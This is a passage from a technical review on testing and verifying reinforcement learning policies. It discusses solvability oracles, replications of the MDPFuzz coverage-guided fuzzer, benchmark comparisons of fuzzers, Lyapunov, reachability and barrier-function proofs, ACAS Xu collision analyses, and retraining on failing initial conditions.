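Such guarantees depend on the test oracle. Pang and colleagues' car can always avoid a collision by not moving, but Kang and colleagues' oracle would count that as a failure because it also requires the car to reach its destination. A tester who adds a requirement to the oracle has to determine again which starts are solvable.

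Kang and colleagues instead ran a second policy from each start where the first policy failed, and kept the failure only if the second policy succeeded. For each task, they chose the most reliable alternative available. These second policies failed in none of the random tests for Mountain Car and the walker, and in 2.5% of the driving tests.

A success by the second policy is direct evidence that the start is solvable, at least in a deterministic simulator. In CARLA, some traffic behavior is random, so the second policy may just have been luckier. The check also discards any solvable start from which both policies fail. If both trained on the same narrow start distribution, they may share the weaknesses that a tester most wants to find.

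In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) search for a safe alternative to the tested policy. To keep the search manageable, they can limit how many times the alternative may depart from the tested policy in each run. If a single departure is enough, changing one decision would have prevented the failure. They then work backwards along the failing run to find the decision that made failure unavoidable.

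This is more informative than a yes or no from a second policy, because it shows the developer which decision to fix. But it requires a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, which most physics simulators don't provide. And if the search finds no safe alternative within its limit, one that departs more often may still exist.

A check that needs less computation compares harder and easier versions of the same starting state. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, reason that a policy that can cope with a road full of cars should also cope when one car is removed. If it crashes only on the emptier road, the crash was avoidable, because the decisions that worked on the fuller road would also have worked on the emptier one.

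For each failing start, the method tries up to 500 slightly harder versions and looks for one where the policy succeeds. On a simulated highway, where the results could be compared with an exact calculation, it identified an average of 71 of the 80 avoidable failures. In a moon-landing task, at least half of all failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have at least doubled the true number of faults.

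The comparison runs both versions with the same random seed, so there is a small risk that it counts a decision as a fault when the decision is sensible on average but turns out badly under one set of random draws. This hardly mattered in the moon-landing task, where 98% of the failures identified this way were also faults when Eniser and colleagues averaged over many random draws.

The method misses starts where the policy also fails on every harder version, which could happen if the policy has never learned to handle a certain kind of obstacle. It also requires knowing which changes make a task easier. Removing a car clearly does, and smoothing the ground for a walking robot probably does too. But a robot trained on rough ground might stumble on a smooth surface, and the method would still count this as the policy's fault.

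### Coverage in testing, training and failure-rate estimation

In fuzz testing, coverage means what the tests have reached. In learning theory, it means how well the training distribution includes the states a good policy would visit. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word in a related sense, for how much of the state space training reaches, and warns that relying on random simulation can leave dangerous gaps. In failure-rate estimation, coverage means how much of the range of failures the sampling reaches.

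These measures can give very different results for the same policy. The agent in the earlier example moves along a row of cells from A to E and was trained only on episodes that began in C. Suppose it always goes left from A and B, so it never reaches the goal at E from either. A tester runs one episode from B, which visits B and A, and one from C, which visits C, D and E.

The tests have now reached every cell, giving 100% state coverage, but they include only one of the two starts that lead to failure. Training coverage is even worse, because no training episode began in A or B. More testing could find the second failing start, but fixing it would require more training or a different policy.

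High coverage in a fuzz test doesn't yield a failure rate. Importance sampling can correct for deliberately favoring dangerous starts, but only if the tester knows how likely each start was to be chosen. A fuzzer's choices depend on the results of all its earlier tests, so the tester usually can't calculate those probabilities.

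## Trials of whether coverage finds more failures

A fuzzer may find many failures even without its coverage measure, so researchers test the measure by running the same fuzzer with and without it. Pang and colleagues did this for MDPFuzz and reported more crashes with coverage. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues repeated the experiment and mostly got the opposite result.

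### Bugs in the original experiment

Without coverage, MDPFuzz still favours sensitive starts and keeps changes that lower the reward. The code that Pang and colleagues released includes this plain fuzzer only for the walker task. That version still calculates the coverage of every walk but doesn't use the result, so it loses the time that dropping coverage should save. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the plain fuzzer had this handicap on every task in the original experiments, because Pang and colleagues suggested building it that way when asked about the missing versions.

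The worst bugs were in Coop Navi, the task in which three agents share a space. The program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the simulator overwrote the stored state as the episode ran. The pool therefore filled with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished, and episodes that began near these states were very short. The program also never ran the slightly altered starting state that the sensitivity score needs. For the walker, about 20% of mutations left the terrain unchanged.

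Mazouni and colleagues repaired the code and ran each version three times per task, with 12 hours of fuzzing per run (24 for CARLA, the driving simulator). The plain fuzzer found more failures on the walker, Coop Navi and ACAS Xu, the aircraft task. The coverage-guided fuzzer found more only on CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, the coverage-guided fuzzer found more failures there too, as in the original paper, so the bugs were probably present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. Repairing the walker's mutations made no difference.

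### A fresh implementation on seven tasks

The repaired program still differed from the published algorithm, for example by capping the density ratios at 1, so Mazouni and colleagues wrote a new program that follows the paper exactly. They added three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and driving a taxi around a grid. Each method got 5,000 tests per run, and the fuzzers used 1,000 of theirs on random starts to fill the pool. They did five runs per task, except for CARLA, which had three.

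Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so mutating initial states helps find failures. But using coverage never increased the number found. The fuzzer without coverage found 175% more failures than the one with it on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, and the two found about the same number on the other five tasks.

The 175% figure is rough because the plain fuzzer's results on ACAS Xu varied widely between runs. The CARLA results also conflict: coverage found more failures in the repaired program but fewer in the new one. Three runs are too few to resolve this conflict, because the simulator's traffic is partly random.

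On Lunar Lander, neither fuzzer did better than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues mapped the policy's failures by running it from four million evenly spaced starts. It failed from about 0.5% of them, and the failing starts were clustered, which should have helped a search. One possible reason it didn't is that the fuzzers save failing starts without mutating them further, so they can't search near one failure for others.

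### The cost of coverage and the quality of its guidance

Using coverage to guide a fuzzer can reduce the number of failures it finds. Calculating coverage takes time that the fuzzer could spend on more tests, and coverage can steer the search towards initial conditions that are less likely to cause failures.

Calculating coverage slowed testing considerably. In the repaired experiments, the plain fuzzer usually needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12, so coverage would have had to at least double the number of failures per test for MDPFuzz to find as many failures in the same time. In CARLA, the simulator is slow, so calculating coverage took up a smaller share of the total time. The plain fuzzer needed 16 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 24, so coverage would have had to raise the number of failures per test by only 50%.

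Calculating whether an episode is new can become impractical for more complicated robots. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) report that this calculation took about 553 seconds per test on a simulated humanoid. Their random tests took about 0.3 seconds each, so the calculation took nearly 1,800 times as long as running an episode. They switched off this part of MDPFuzz for the humanoid.

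Faster code could reduce the overhead, but the seven-task experiment shows that the guidance was also poor. Coverage didn't help even when both fuzzers ran the same number of tests, which removed the plain fuzzer's speed advantage.

A check of MDPFuzz's settings suggests why. Mazouni and colleagues raised the density threshold for a "new" sequence from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1. This made little difference because most densities were either close to zero or enormous, as products of so many ratios tend to be. With almost no values in between, density is a poor measure of how new an episode is. They also tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and how fast the model updates, and none was consistently best.

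These results are evidence against MDPFuzz's density model. Other coverage measures could do better, and Mazouni and colleagues say that a general conclusion needs more research.

### Six methods on three tasks

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the diffusion-based G-Model, and QDFuzz, which uses quality-diversity search. Each method ran five times on each of three tasks, for 12 hours per run. A crash counted only if a second policy succeeded from the same start. The table gives the average number of crashes and, in brackets, crashes as a percentage of tests.

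| Method | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91) | 8,026 (1.81) | 157 (6.61) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31) | 11,945 (3.32) | 291 (15.19) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21) | 1,000 (1.14) | 140 (6.33) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49) | 1,050 (1.04) | 188 (7.92) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21) | 97 (1.32) | 77 (3.81) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20) | 7,330 (5.56) | 195 (9.02) |

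MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks. Its lead on the walker is clear, but its lead over random testing on Mountain Car is only 2%, about the size of the variation between runs. On CARLA, its crash count varied by 55% between runs, and the counts for CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz varied by 42% to 68%, so five runs are too few to rank these four reliably.

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it wastes no time between tests. It ran 445,000 walks in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,413. SeqDivFuzz's tests also caused crashes less often than random ones on both the walker and CARLA, as did CureFuzz's. These are the two mutation-based fuzzers in the comparison that explicitly reward unfamiliar sequences of states.

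Both fuzzers also ran out of starting states to mutate, within four hours on Mountain Car and eight on the walker. CureFuzz found 1,000 walker crashes in each of its five runs, which looks more like a built-in limit than a measurement of the policy.

The best evidence for rewarding variety is that 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests on the walker caused a crash. If only a few tests were practical, as on a physical robot, QDFuzz would have been the best choice for that task. However, its search also favours low rewards, and Lin and colleagues observed that a quality-diversity fuzzer concentrates on mutating a failure once it has found one. The high percentage could come from mutating known failures in this way.

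### Whether the winning MDPFuzz used coverage

MDPFuzz's win may or may not support coverage, depending on which version Kang and colleagues ran. They cite the replication's finding that simpler fuzzers often do better than coverage-guided ones, and say they therefore adopted MDPFuzz's "updated version". This description doesn't establish whether they used the density model. The replication's program can run with or without it, according to its PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

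Kang and colleagues' MDPFuzz seems to have run with coverage turned off, judging by the number of walks it completed. It ran 359,000 in 12 hours, 81% as many as random testing. In the replication, the coverage calculation took more than half of the program's time, and at that rate MDPFuzz would have completed fewer than half as many walks as random testing. Kang and colleagues may have had a much faster implementation, but running without coverage is the simpler explanation.

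If coverage was off, the plain fuzzer won, which agrees with the replication. Even if coverage was on, the win doesn't show that coverage helped, because the comparison didn't include a plain fuzzer.

This may also explain why an earlier comparison had the opposite result. He et al. reported 658 walker crashes for their own CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz, also in 12 hours. The version of MDPFuzz they tested still calculated coverage for every walk.

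### Crash counts and the variety of crashes

Kang and colleagues count a crash as unique if either its start or its trajectory differs from those of other crashes. This is a weak requirement. Every walker terrain has 45 neighbours that differ from it in only one of its 15 numbers. If a pit makes the robot fall, many of those neighbours contain the same pit, and each counts as another unique crash.

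They therefore also grouped the crashes by similar starts and, separately, by similar trajectories, using measures from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025). The table gives the average number of groups. The lowest possible average seems to be two, and nearly every average on Mountain Car was at or close to that.

| Method | Walker: starts | Walker: trajectories | CARLA: starts | CARLA: trajectories |
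|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes (291) but only two groups of trajectories in every run. SeqDivFuzz found 77 crashes in four times as many groups, so a developer repairing the driving policy might learn more from them.

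On the walker, MDPFuzz's falls formed 13 groups, not clearly fewer than random testing's 15.8, so Kang and colleagues' description of its crashes as mostly similar fits CARLA better than the walker. SeqDivFuzz found the most varied starts but only two groups of trajectories (the paper's text mislabels SeqDivFuzz's figure of 8.0 as trajectory diversity). Either different terrains led to the same few kinds of fall, or 97 falls were too few to form more groups.

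Kang and colleagues also report that the six methods found almost entirely different failing starts, and conclude that the methods explore different regions. They may be right, but the small overlap is weak evidence for this, because even two runs of the same random tester would share few failures. If about 17 million terrains make the walker fall, two independent random samples of 8,026 and 11,945 of them would have only about six in common.

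The locations of the failures are more informative. On Coop Navi, He and colleagues found that G-Model caused 185 collisions, mostly when agents were near the edge of the space. CureFuzz caused only 85, but from positions throughout the space, and it covered nearly three times as much of the state space on the coarsest grid. Mazouni and colleagues plotted the failures from their seven tasks and saw little difference between methods on four of them. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found more widely scattered failures than either fuzzer.

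In other kinds of testing too, higher coverage does not always mean more failures. *FairTest* (2026) searches for cases in which a team of agents behaves unfairly. In three of its six test configurations, a competing method found far fewer failures, but those failures covered more of the state space.

Rewarding variety can also help a search find more failures. Bartlett and colleagues modified Indago, Biagiola and Tonella's tool for finding starts with a high predicted chance of failure, to search for varied tests as well. It then found up to 83% more unique failures of a self-driving car and up to 40% more of a parking agent. This supports rewarding variety, though counting unique failures favours a search that avoids repeats. The modified tool rewards variety among tests, so the result doesn't show that a measure of visited states such as MDPFuzz's would help.

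### Using knowledge of the task

A tester often knows which starts are hard before running any of them. For example, a pole is harder to balance if the cart starts near the end of its track and is moving fast. Lin and colleagues use this kind of knowledge in Prior Random Testing, a method that chooses tests without using the policy's behaviour.

The method sets the numbers in each new test one at a time, choosing values far from those in earlier tests. Suppose a number can range from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next value will be close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away. To choose the next number, the method considers only the earlier tests that had a similar value for the first.

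This favours the edges of the range, where the hardest starts usually are. On Mountain Car, the hardest start should be in the middle, with the car at rest in the valley, so the tester sets the method to swap the middle and the edges.

Lin and colleagues tested policies that fail on between 56 and 226 of every 100,000 random starts. For the three simpler tasks, they used other agents to verify that the task could be solved from the starts where the policies failed. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

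| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 (no coverage) |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. But on the humanoid, its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search could be due to chance.

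MDPFuzz did badly on Cart Pole because every successful episode earns the same reward, so reward can't guide the search toward failures. On Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures and guide the search to them.

But the figure of 96 is too favorable, because Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 passing tests to learn from and don't appear to count them. If those tests were included, MDPFuzz would need nearly as many tests on Mountain Car as random testing. Running 2,000 random tests would alone have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure.

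Prior Random Testing combines knowledge of difficulty with an even spread of starts, which is a form of coverage. Lin and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so the spread may explain some of the method's performance. Their comparison also stops at the first failure, so it is weak evidence of which method would find the most failures in 12 hours. By Lin and colleagues' measure of spread, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz generated less varied starts than random testing on all four tasks. Mutation keeps a fuzzer close to starts it already has, even when it is looking for new behaviour.

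### Tests that stay hard for other policies

Lin and colleagues also found that agents trained with different algorithms share some of their failure regions. A tester could therefore save difficult starts and reuse them on later policies. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues tried this in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using simplified versions of four Atari games. For each game, they trained more than 100 policies and used some of the best to choose the tests. A policy failed a start if it lost within ten steps. They kept a start only if at least one of those selected policies passed it, and scored its difficulty by the proportion that failed.

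They then ran the chosen tests on 20 other policies. Solvable starts that MDPFuzz found by testing a single policy made these policies fail 24% of the time in Breakout and 88% of the time in Space Invaders. Using 15 policies to choose among the same failures raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Each added policy made the tests harder by a smaller amount, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of policies.

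The extra policies also helped remove starts that may be impossible. Of MDPFuzz's failures, 38% in Space Invaders and 89% in Seaquest were confirmed as solvable. The rest may still be solvable, but counting them all as faults of the tested policy could greatly overstate its faults.

Betten and colleagues kept their tests varied by sorting them on a grid, according to how confident the policies were at the start and how much their later observations differed, and keeping only the hardest test in each cell. They compared this with taking the 2,500 hardest tests overall. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the 2,500 hardest tests, so those tests mostly exposed weaknesses that this policy did not share with the others. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

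The grid also increased state coverage in three of the four games. In Space Invaders, the number of different observations per test rose from 2.3 to 30.9. Part of this increase may come from longer survival, because a policy that loses immediately has little time to reach new states. The more even spread of passes is better evidence that the grid made the tests more varied.

### Coverage as a guide to variety and when to stop

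Coverage could be useful even if it doesn't find more crashes, because measuring novelty is a reasonable way to look for varied failures.

Testing this properly would require running the same fuzzer with and without coverage, at equal time and at an equal number of tests. The experimenters would then count the separate causes among, say, 100 solvable failures from each version, using a criterion that the fuzzer didn't optimise. One option is to find the decision that made each failure unavoidable, as Jain and colleagues do. Grouping failures by the states visited would unfairly favour a fuzzer that had searched for new states.

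Coverage might also help a tester decide when to stop. In ordinary software, code that no test has run is an obvious reason to continue. For policies, its usefulness for this depends on what the tester counts. On the finest grid that He and colleagues used, their fuzzer reached only about 0.01% of the cells for the driving policy, so a tester who waited for full coverage would never stop.

With a coarse measure, by contrast, a tester could reach full coverage and quite possibly find no failures. Guo and colleagues describe a measure under which coverage is full once the tests have reached every combination of values for any two features of the state. The walker's terrain lists have 1,680 such combinations, and each terrain contains 105 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen terrains could cover them all. But a policy that falls on 1.6% of terrains has about a 62% chance of passing 30 random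 ones, and there is no obvious reason why 30 chosen for coverage would find a failure much more often.

A good stopping rule would have to provide information about the failure rate beyond what the number of tests provides, which is already an upper limit when the starts are random. To check whether coverage does, researchers could give many policies the same number of tests, keep those that pass them all, and measure each one's failure rate with a much larger set of random tests. If the policies with higher coverage failed less often, coverage would be a useful reason to stop testing; otherwise, testers could just count the tests.

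## Mathematical proofs of safety for a set of initial conditions

A proof can establish that a policy is safe from every initial condition in a region, including untested ones. But it requires a mathematical model of how the system moves, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, a bit like its energy. (Lyapunov exponents are a different idea.) *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses these conditions, with the goal at state 0:

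$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)\ \text{ for every other state } x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the policy's action and $f$ gives the next state. $V$ is therefore lowest at the goal and falls at every step.

If the conditions hold at every state where $V$ is below some level $c$, a trajectory that starts in this level set can't leave it, because $V$ would have to rise. It also can't settle anywhere except the goal, because $V$ keeps falling everywhere else. Every start in the level set therefore leads to the goal. The region of attraction is the set of all starts that lead to the goal, so the proof shows that the level set is part of it.

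### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an object at position $x$ drifts away from 0, and a motor with force $u$ between −1 and 1 pushes it back:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,(x_t+u_t)$$

Let $V(x)=x^2$, and let the initial policy be the weak policy $u=-0.5x$. A verifier searches for a state where $V$ does not decrease, and might return $x=0.4$. The object then moves to 0.42, so $V$ rises from 0.160 to 0.176. Retraining on this counterexample might strengthen the policy to $u=-2x$, up to the motor's limit. The object now moves from 0.4 to 0.36, and $V$ falls to 0.130.

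Up to a distance of 0.5, each step multiplies the position by 0.9. Further out, the motor is at its limit and the next position is $1.1x-0.1$ (for positive $x$), which is closer to 0 as long as $x<1$. So $V$ falls everywhere between −1 and 1, and every start in that range leads to the goal. From 1.1, the object moves away to 1.11, and retraining can't fix this because the motor is already pushing as hard as it can. Starts at a distance of 1 or more are unsolvable, so the proof covers every solvable start in this example.

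The verifier can't check each position separately, so it checks whole intervals. An object that starts between 0.2 and 0.3 moves to a position between 0.18 and 0.27. $V$ is at least 0.040 before the step and at most 0.073 after it, which doesn't prove that $V$ decreases. The verifier therefore splits the interval and checks the pieces. Between 0.20 and 0.21, $V$ is at least 0.040 before the step and at most 0.036 after it, which proves that $V$ decreases for every position in that piece. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved the decrease for every piece or found a real counterexample.

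With bounds this simple, the procedure would never finish, because the pieces have to become ever smaller near the goal. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) leaves out a tiny region around the goal for a similar numerical reason. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a method that also covers the states near the goal.

### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

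For most robots, nobody can write down a suitable $V$ directly. Chang and colleagues train a neural network to represent it and adjust the policy at the same time. Training penalises the network at sampled states where $V$ violates one of the conditions. A solver then searches for further violations, and the learner trains on any it finds. The loop ends when the solver proves that none are left. *PolarNet* (2026) describes this combination of a learner and a falsifier (here, the solver) as a common scheme.

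Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build some of the conditions into the function itself:

$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)|+\big\|(\epsilon I+R^{T}R)(x-x^*)\big\|_1$$

where $\phi$ is the network, $x^*$ the goal, $R$ a learned matrix, $I$ the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ a small positive number. The network term is never negative, and the matrix term is positive everywhere except at the goal. The verifier therefore only has to check that $V$ falls. During training, a fast gradient search supplies the counterexamples, much as in attacks on observations, and the slower verifier runs only afterwards.

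Yang and colleagues also certify larger regions than earlier methods, which checked a whole box of states but kept only the largest level set that fit inside it. In a two-dimensional example, the box is a square and the level set is a circle covering 79% of it. In six dimensions, the equivalent ball would fill only 8% of the box. Yang and colleagues let the level set extend past the box and certify the part inside, provided that no step from there leads out of the box. In the two-dimensional example, this certifies the whole square.

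### The size of the systems verified

Verification takes much longer as the number of state variables grows. Yang and colleagues' verifier needed 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables moving in a vertical plane. When the quadrotor could observe only six lidar distances, the proof also had to cover errors in its state estimate, which raised the number of variables to eight and the time to 8.9 hours. Halving every variable's range once gives 256 boxes for eight variables and nearly 17 million for the 24 numbers that BipedalWalker's policy observes.

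*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from competing methods. Its verification was up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the solver Chang and colleagues used. These ratios show progress, but they don't measure what share of solvable starts the regions cover. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

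Most of these policies were also easier to verify than an ordinary reinforcement learning policy, trained only for reward, would be. Chang and colleagues' policies are almost always linear, so the Lyapunov function is usually the only neural network. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights in training because this makes the proof easier.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with a set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this for each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, starting from any of the initial states is safe for the number of steps calculated.

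The calculated sets are usually too large, and the excess can build up with each step. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the object starts between 0.4 and 0.5. A crude method bounds the position and the motor force separately, ignoring that the policy pushes harder when the object is further out. Each step then makes the calculated interval 30% wider. After five steps it is 0.37 wide, while the true interval is 0.06 wide. A verifier could therefore report a collision as possible when it can't happen. Akinwande and colleagues reduce this problem by tracking how the policy's actions depend on the state over several steps.

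A benchmark task in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) gives an idea of the scale of these proofs. A network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front for 50 steps, or five seconds. The initial gap can be anything from 79 to 100 metres, but each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second.

The analysis can also run backward from the unsafe states to find the initial conditions that lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

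### Barrier functions and random dynamics

A barrier function proves that a policy avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches a goal. The function is positive at the permitted initial states and negative in unsafe states, and a verifier checks that no step takes its value from positive to negative. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) checks such conditions for simple planar vehicles over stated ranges of speed and obstacle size. Without such a check, a learned barrier gives no guarantee. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) guarantees that a vehicle's commands stay within its physical limits, but describes its protection against unsafe states as approximate because the barrier is learned.

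When the dynamics are random, $V$ may rise by chance, so the proof requires only that it doesn't rise on average. A non-negative function with this property is a supermartingale, and it satisfies

$$P(V\text{ ever reaches }L)\le \frac{V(x_0)}{L}$$

Suppose $V$ is 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. If the policy had more than a 1% chance of reaching an unsafe state, the average of $V$ would have to rise above 1, which the condition rules out. The chance of failure is therefore at most 1%, however long the episode lasts. This bound holds for each start separately, so it doesn't depend on the distribution of starts.

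In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train a neural network as a certificate of this type. The certificate bounds the probability that the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. They tested the method on three reinforcement learning tasks, and it can also check an existing policy. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

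### Proofs and collisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of over 2 GB. Researchers then trained 45 small networks of 300 neurons each to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Every second, one of the networks advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

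*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that proved several properties of these networks. For example, it proved in a total of 7.8 hours that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Not every property held, and the solver timed out on some. Such checks have become much faster since then, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed only 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property.

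Yet Pang and colleagues found ACAS Xu collisions by fuzzing, all from initial conditions they consider solvable. The proofs can still hold, because they concern single decisions and a collision results from a series of them. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right turns would satisfy the property because it would never advise "clear of conflict", but its aircraft would keep an almost straight course and hit the other aircraft.

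Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters by working backwards from near-collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found a collision within a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

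Random simulation found such cases much more slowly. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when the vertical gap was closing.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. They changed the system to round its inputs to a grid before running the network, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. By checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, they proved that there were no collisions when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a range that covers 18% of the speeds the system is supposed to handle. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, which don't round their inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

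*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gives an earlier proof for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. According to Bak and Tran, the proof for the horizontal system took 227 hours of processor time with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Their own method proved a rounded version of ACAS Xu safe at the same speeds in about a minute.

Proofs about single decisions can still establish the safety of whole encounters if they show that each decision keeps a safe choice available. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with the set of advisories that earlier work had proved safe in each situation. Following any advisory in the set leaves the aircraft with another safe one to follow, so a network that always chooses from the set keeps the aircraft safe indefinitely.

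They applied this to vertical collision-avoidance networks with 270 neurons, for intruders in level flight. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", two of the eight tested, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For the other six, the analysis found thousands of regions with unsafe decisions. In one example, a network issued a "descend" advisory to a climbing aircraft, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and even the two safe cases failed when the intruder was climbing or descending.

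Aviation researchers have also tried to guarantee that a network matches the original table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine a network that reproduces at least 97% of the entries with a small table that corrects the rest. The combination matches the original table at every grid point. This doesn't prove that the aircraft won't collide, because the original table could itself be unsafe, as Teuber and colleagues report of an early ACAS X design.

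### Limits of the proofs

A small error in the model can make a proof invalid for the real system. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the real drift is 20% stronger than in the model. The motor can then hold the object only up to a distance of 0.83, so starts between 0.83 and 1 fail even though the proof covers them. This matters when the model is learned. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains a network to imitate the dynamics before looking for a Lyapunov function. A quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also replaces the equations of motion with a small network. A proof about that network applies to the real quadrotor only if there is a bound on the difference between the two.

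Policies that take camera input are even harder to verify, because the verifier needs a formula for what the policy observes in each state. Yang and colleagues wrote one for six lidar rays above flat ground but left images to future work. A formula for a camera would have to cover the lighting, textures and every object in view.

Researchers also tend to choose regions where a proof is possible. One task in *POLAR-Express* (2023) starts from a square only 0.1 wide, and Bak and Tran chose their speed range after the proof for the full range failed. A controller may still work from starts outside its certified region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball that appears to work from a larger region than the proof covers.

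Testing can cover the starts that a proof leaves out. Suppose a certified region contains 95% of the start distribution and the model is accurate. If the policy then passes 3,000 random tests from the other 5%, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate there, and about 1 in 20,000 on its overall failure rate. Random testing alone would need 60,000 passes to give the same overall limit.

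## Retraining policies on initial conditions that caused failures

A policy that fails from certain initial conditions can be retrained on them. It will usually then succeed in those cases, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the policy may have learned to handle only those cases. Retraining also changes how the policy behaves from other initial conditions, so it can create new failures while removing old ones. A better test is to search for failures again in the retrained policy.

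### Random starts and automatic curricula

The simplest remedy is to train from a broader distribution of initial conditions, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did for their walker. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the whole simulator. It randomises properties such as friction, mass, lighting and surface textures in each training episode, so the policy can't rely on one exact version of the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues automated this for their robot hand by widening a property's range once the policy performed well at the edge of that range.

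Randomisation helps mainly with the conditions that the tester thought to vary. For example, Fei and colleagues retrained on varied cameras, lighting and textures, but this helped little with changed arm poses. Drawing initial conditions at random also means that most training is on ones the policy already handles.

Automatic curricula try to spend training time where the agent can still learn something. Prioritised level replay keeps a list of levels (terrains, mazes or other initial conditions) and scores each by the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. It then replays level $i$ with probability

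$$P(i)\propto\left(\frac{1}{\operatorname{rank}(i)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

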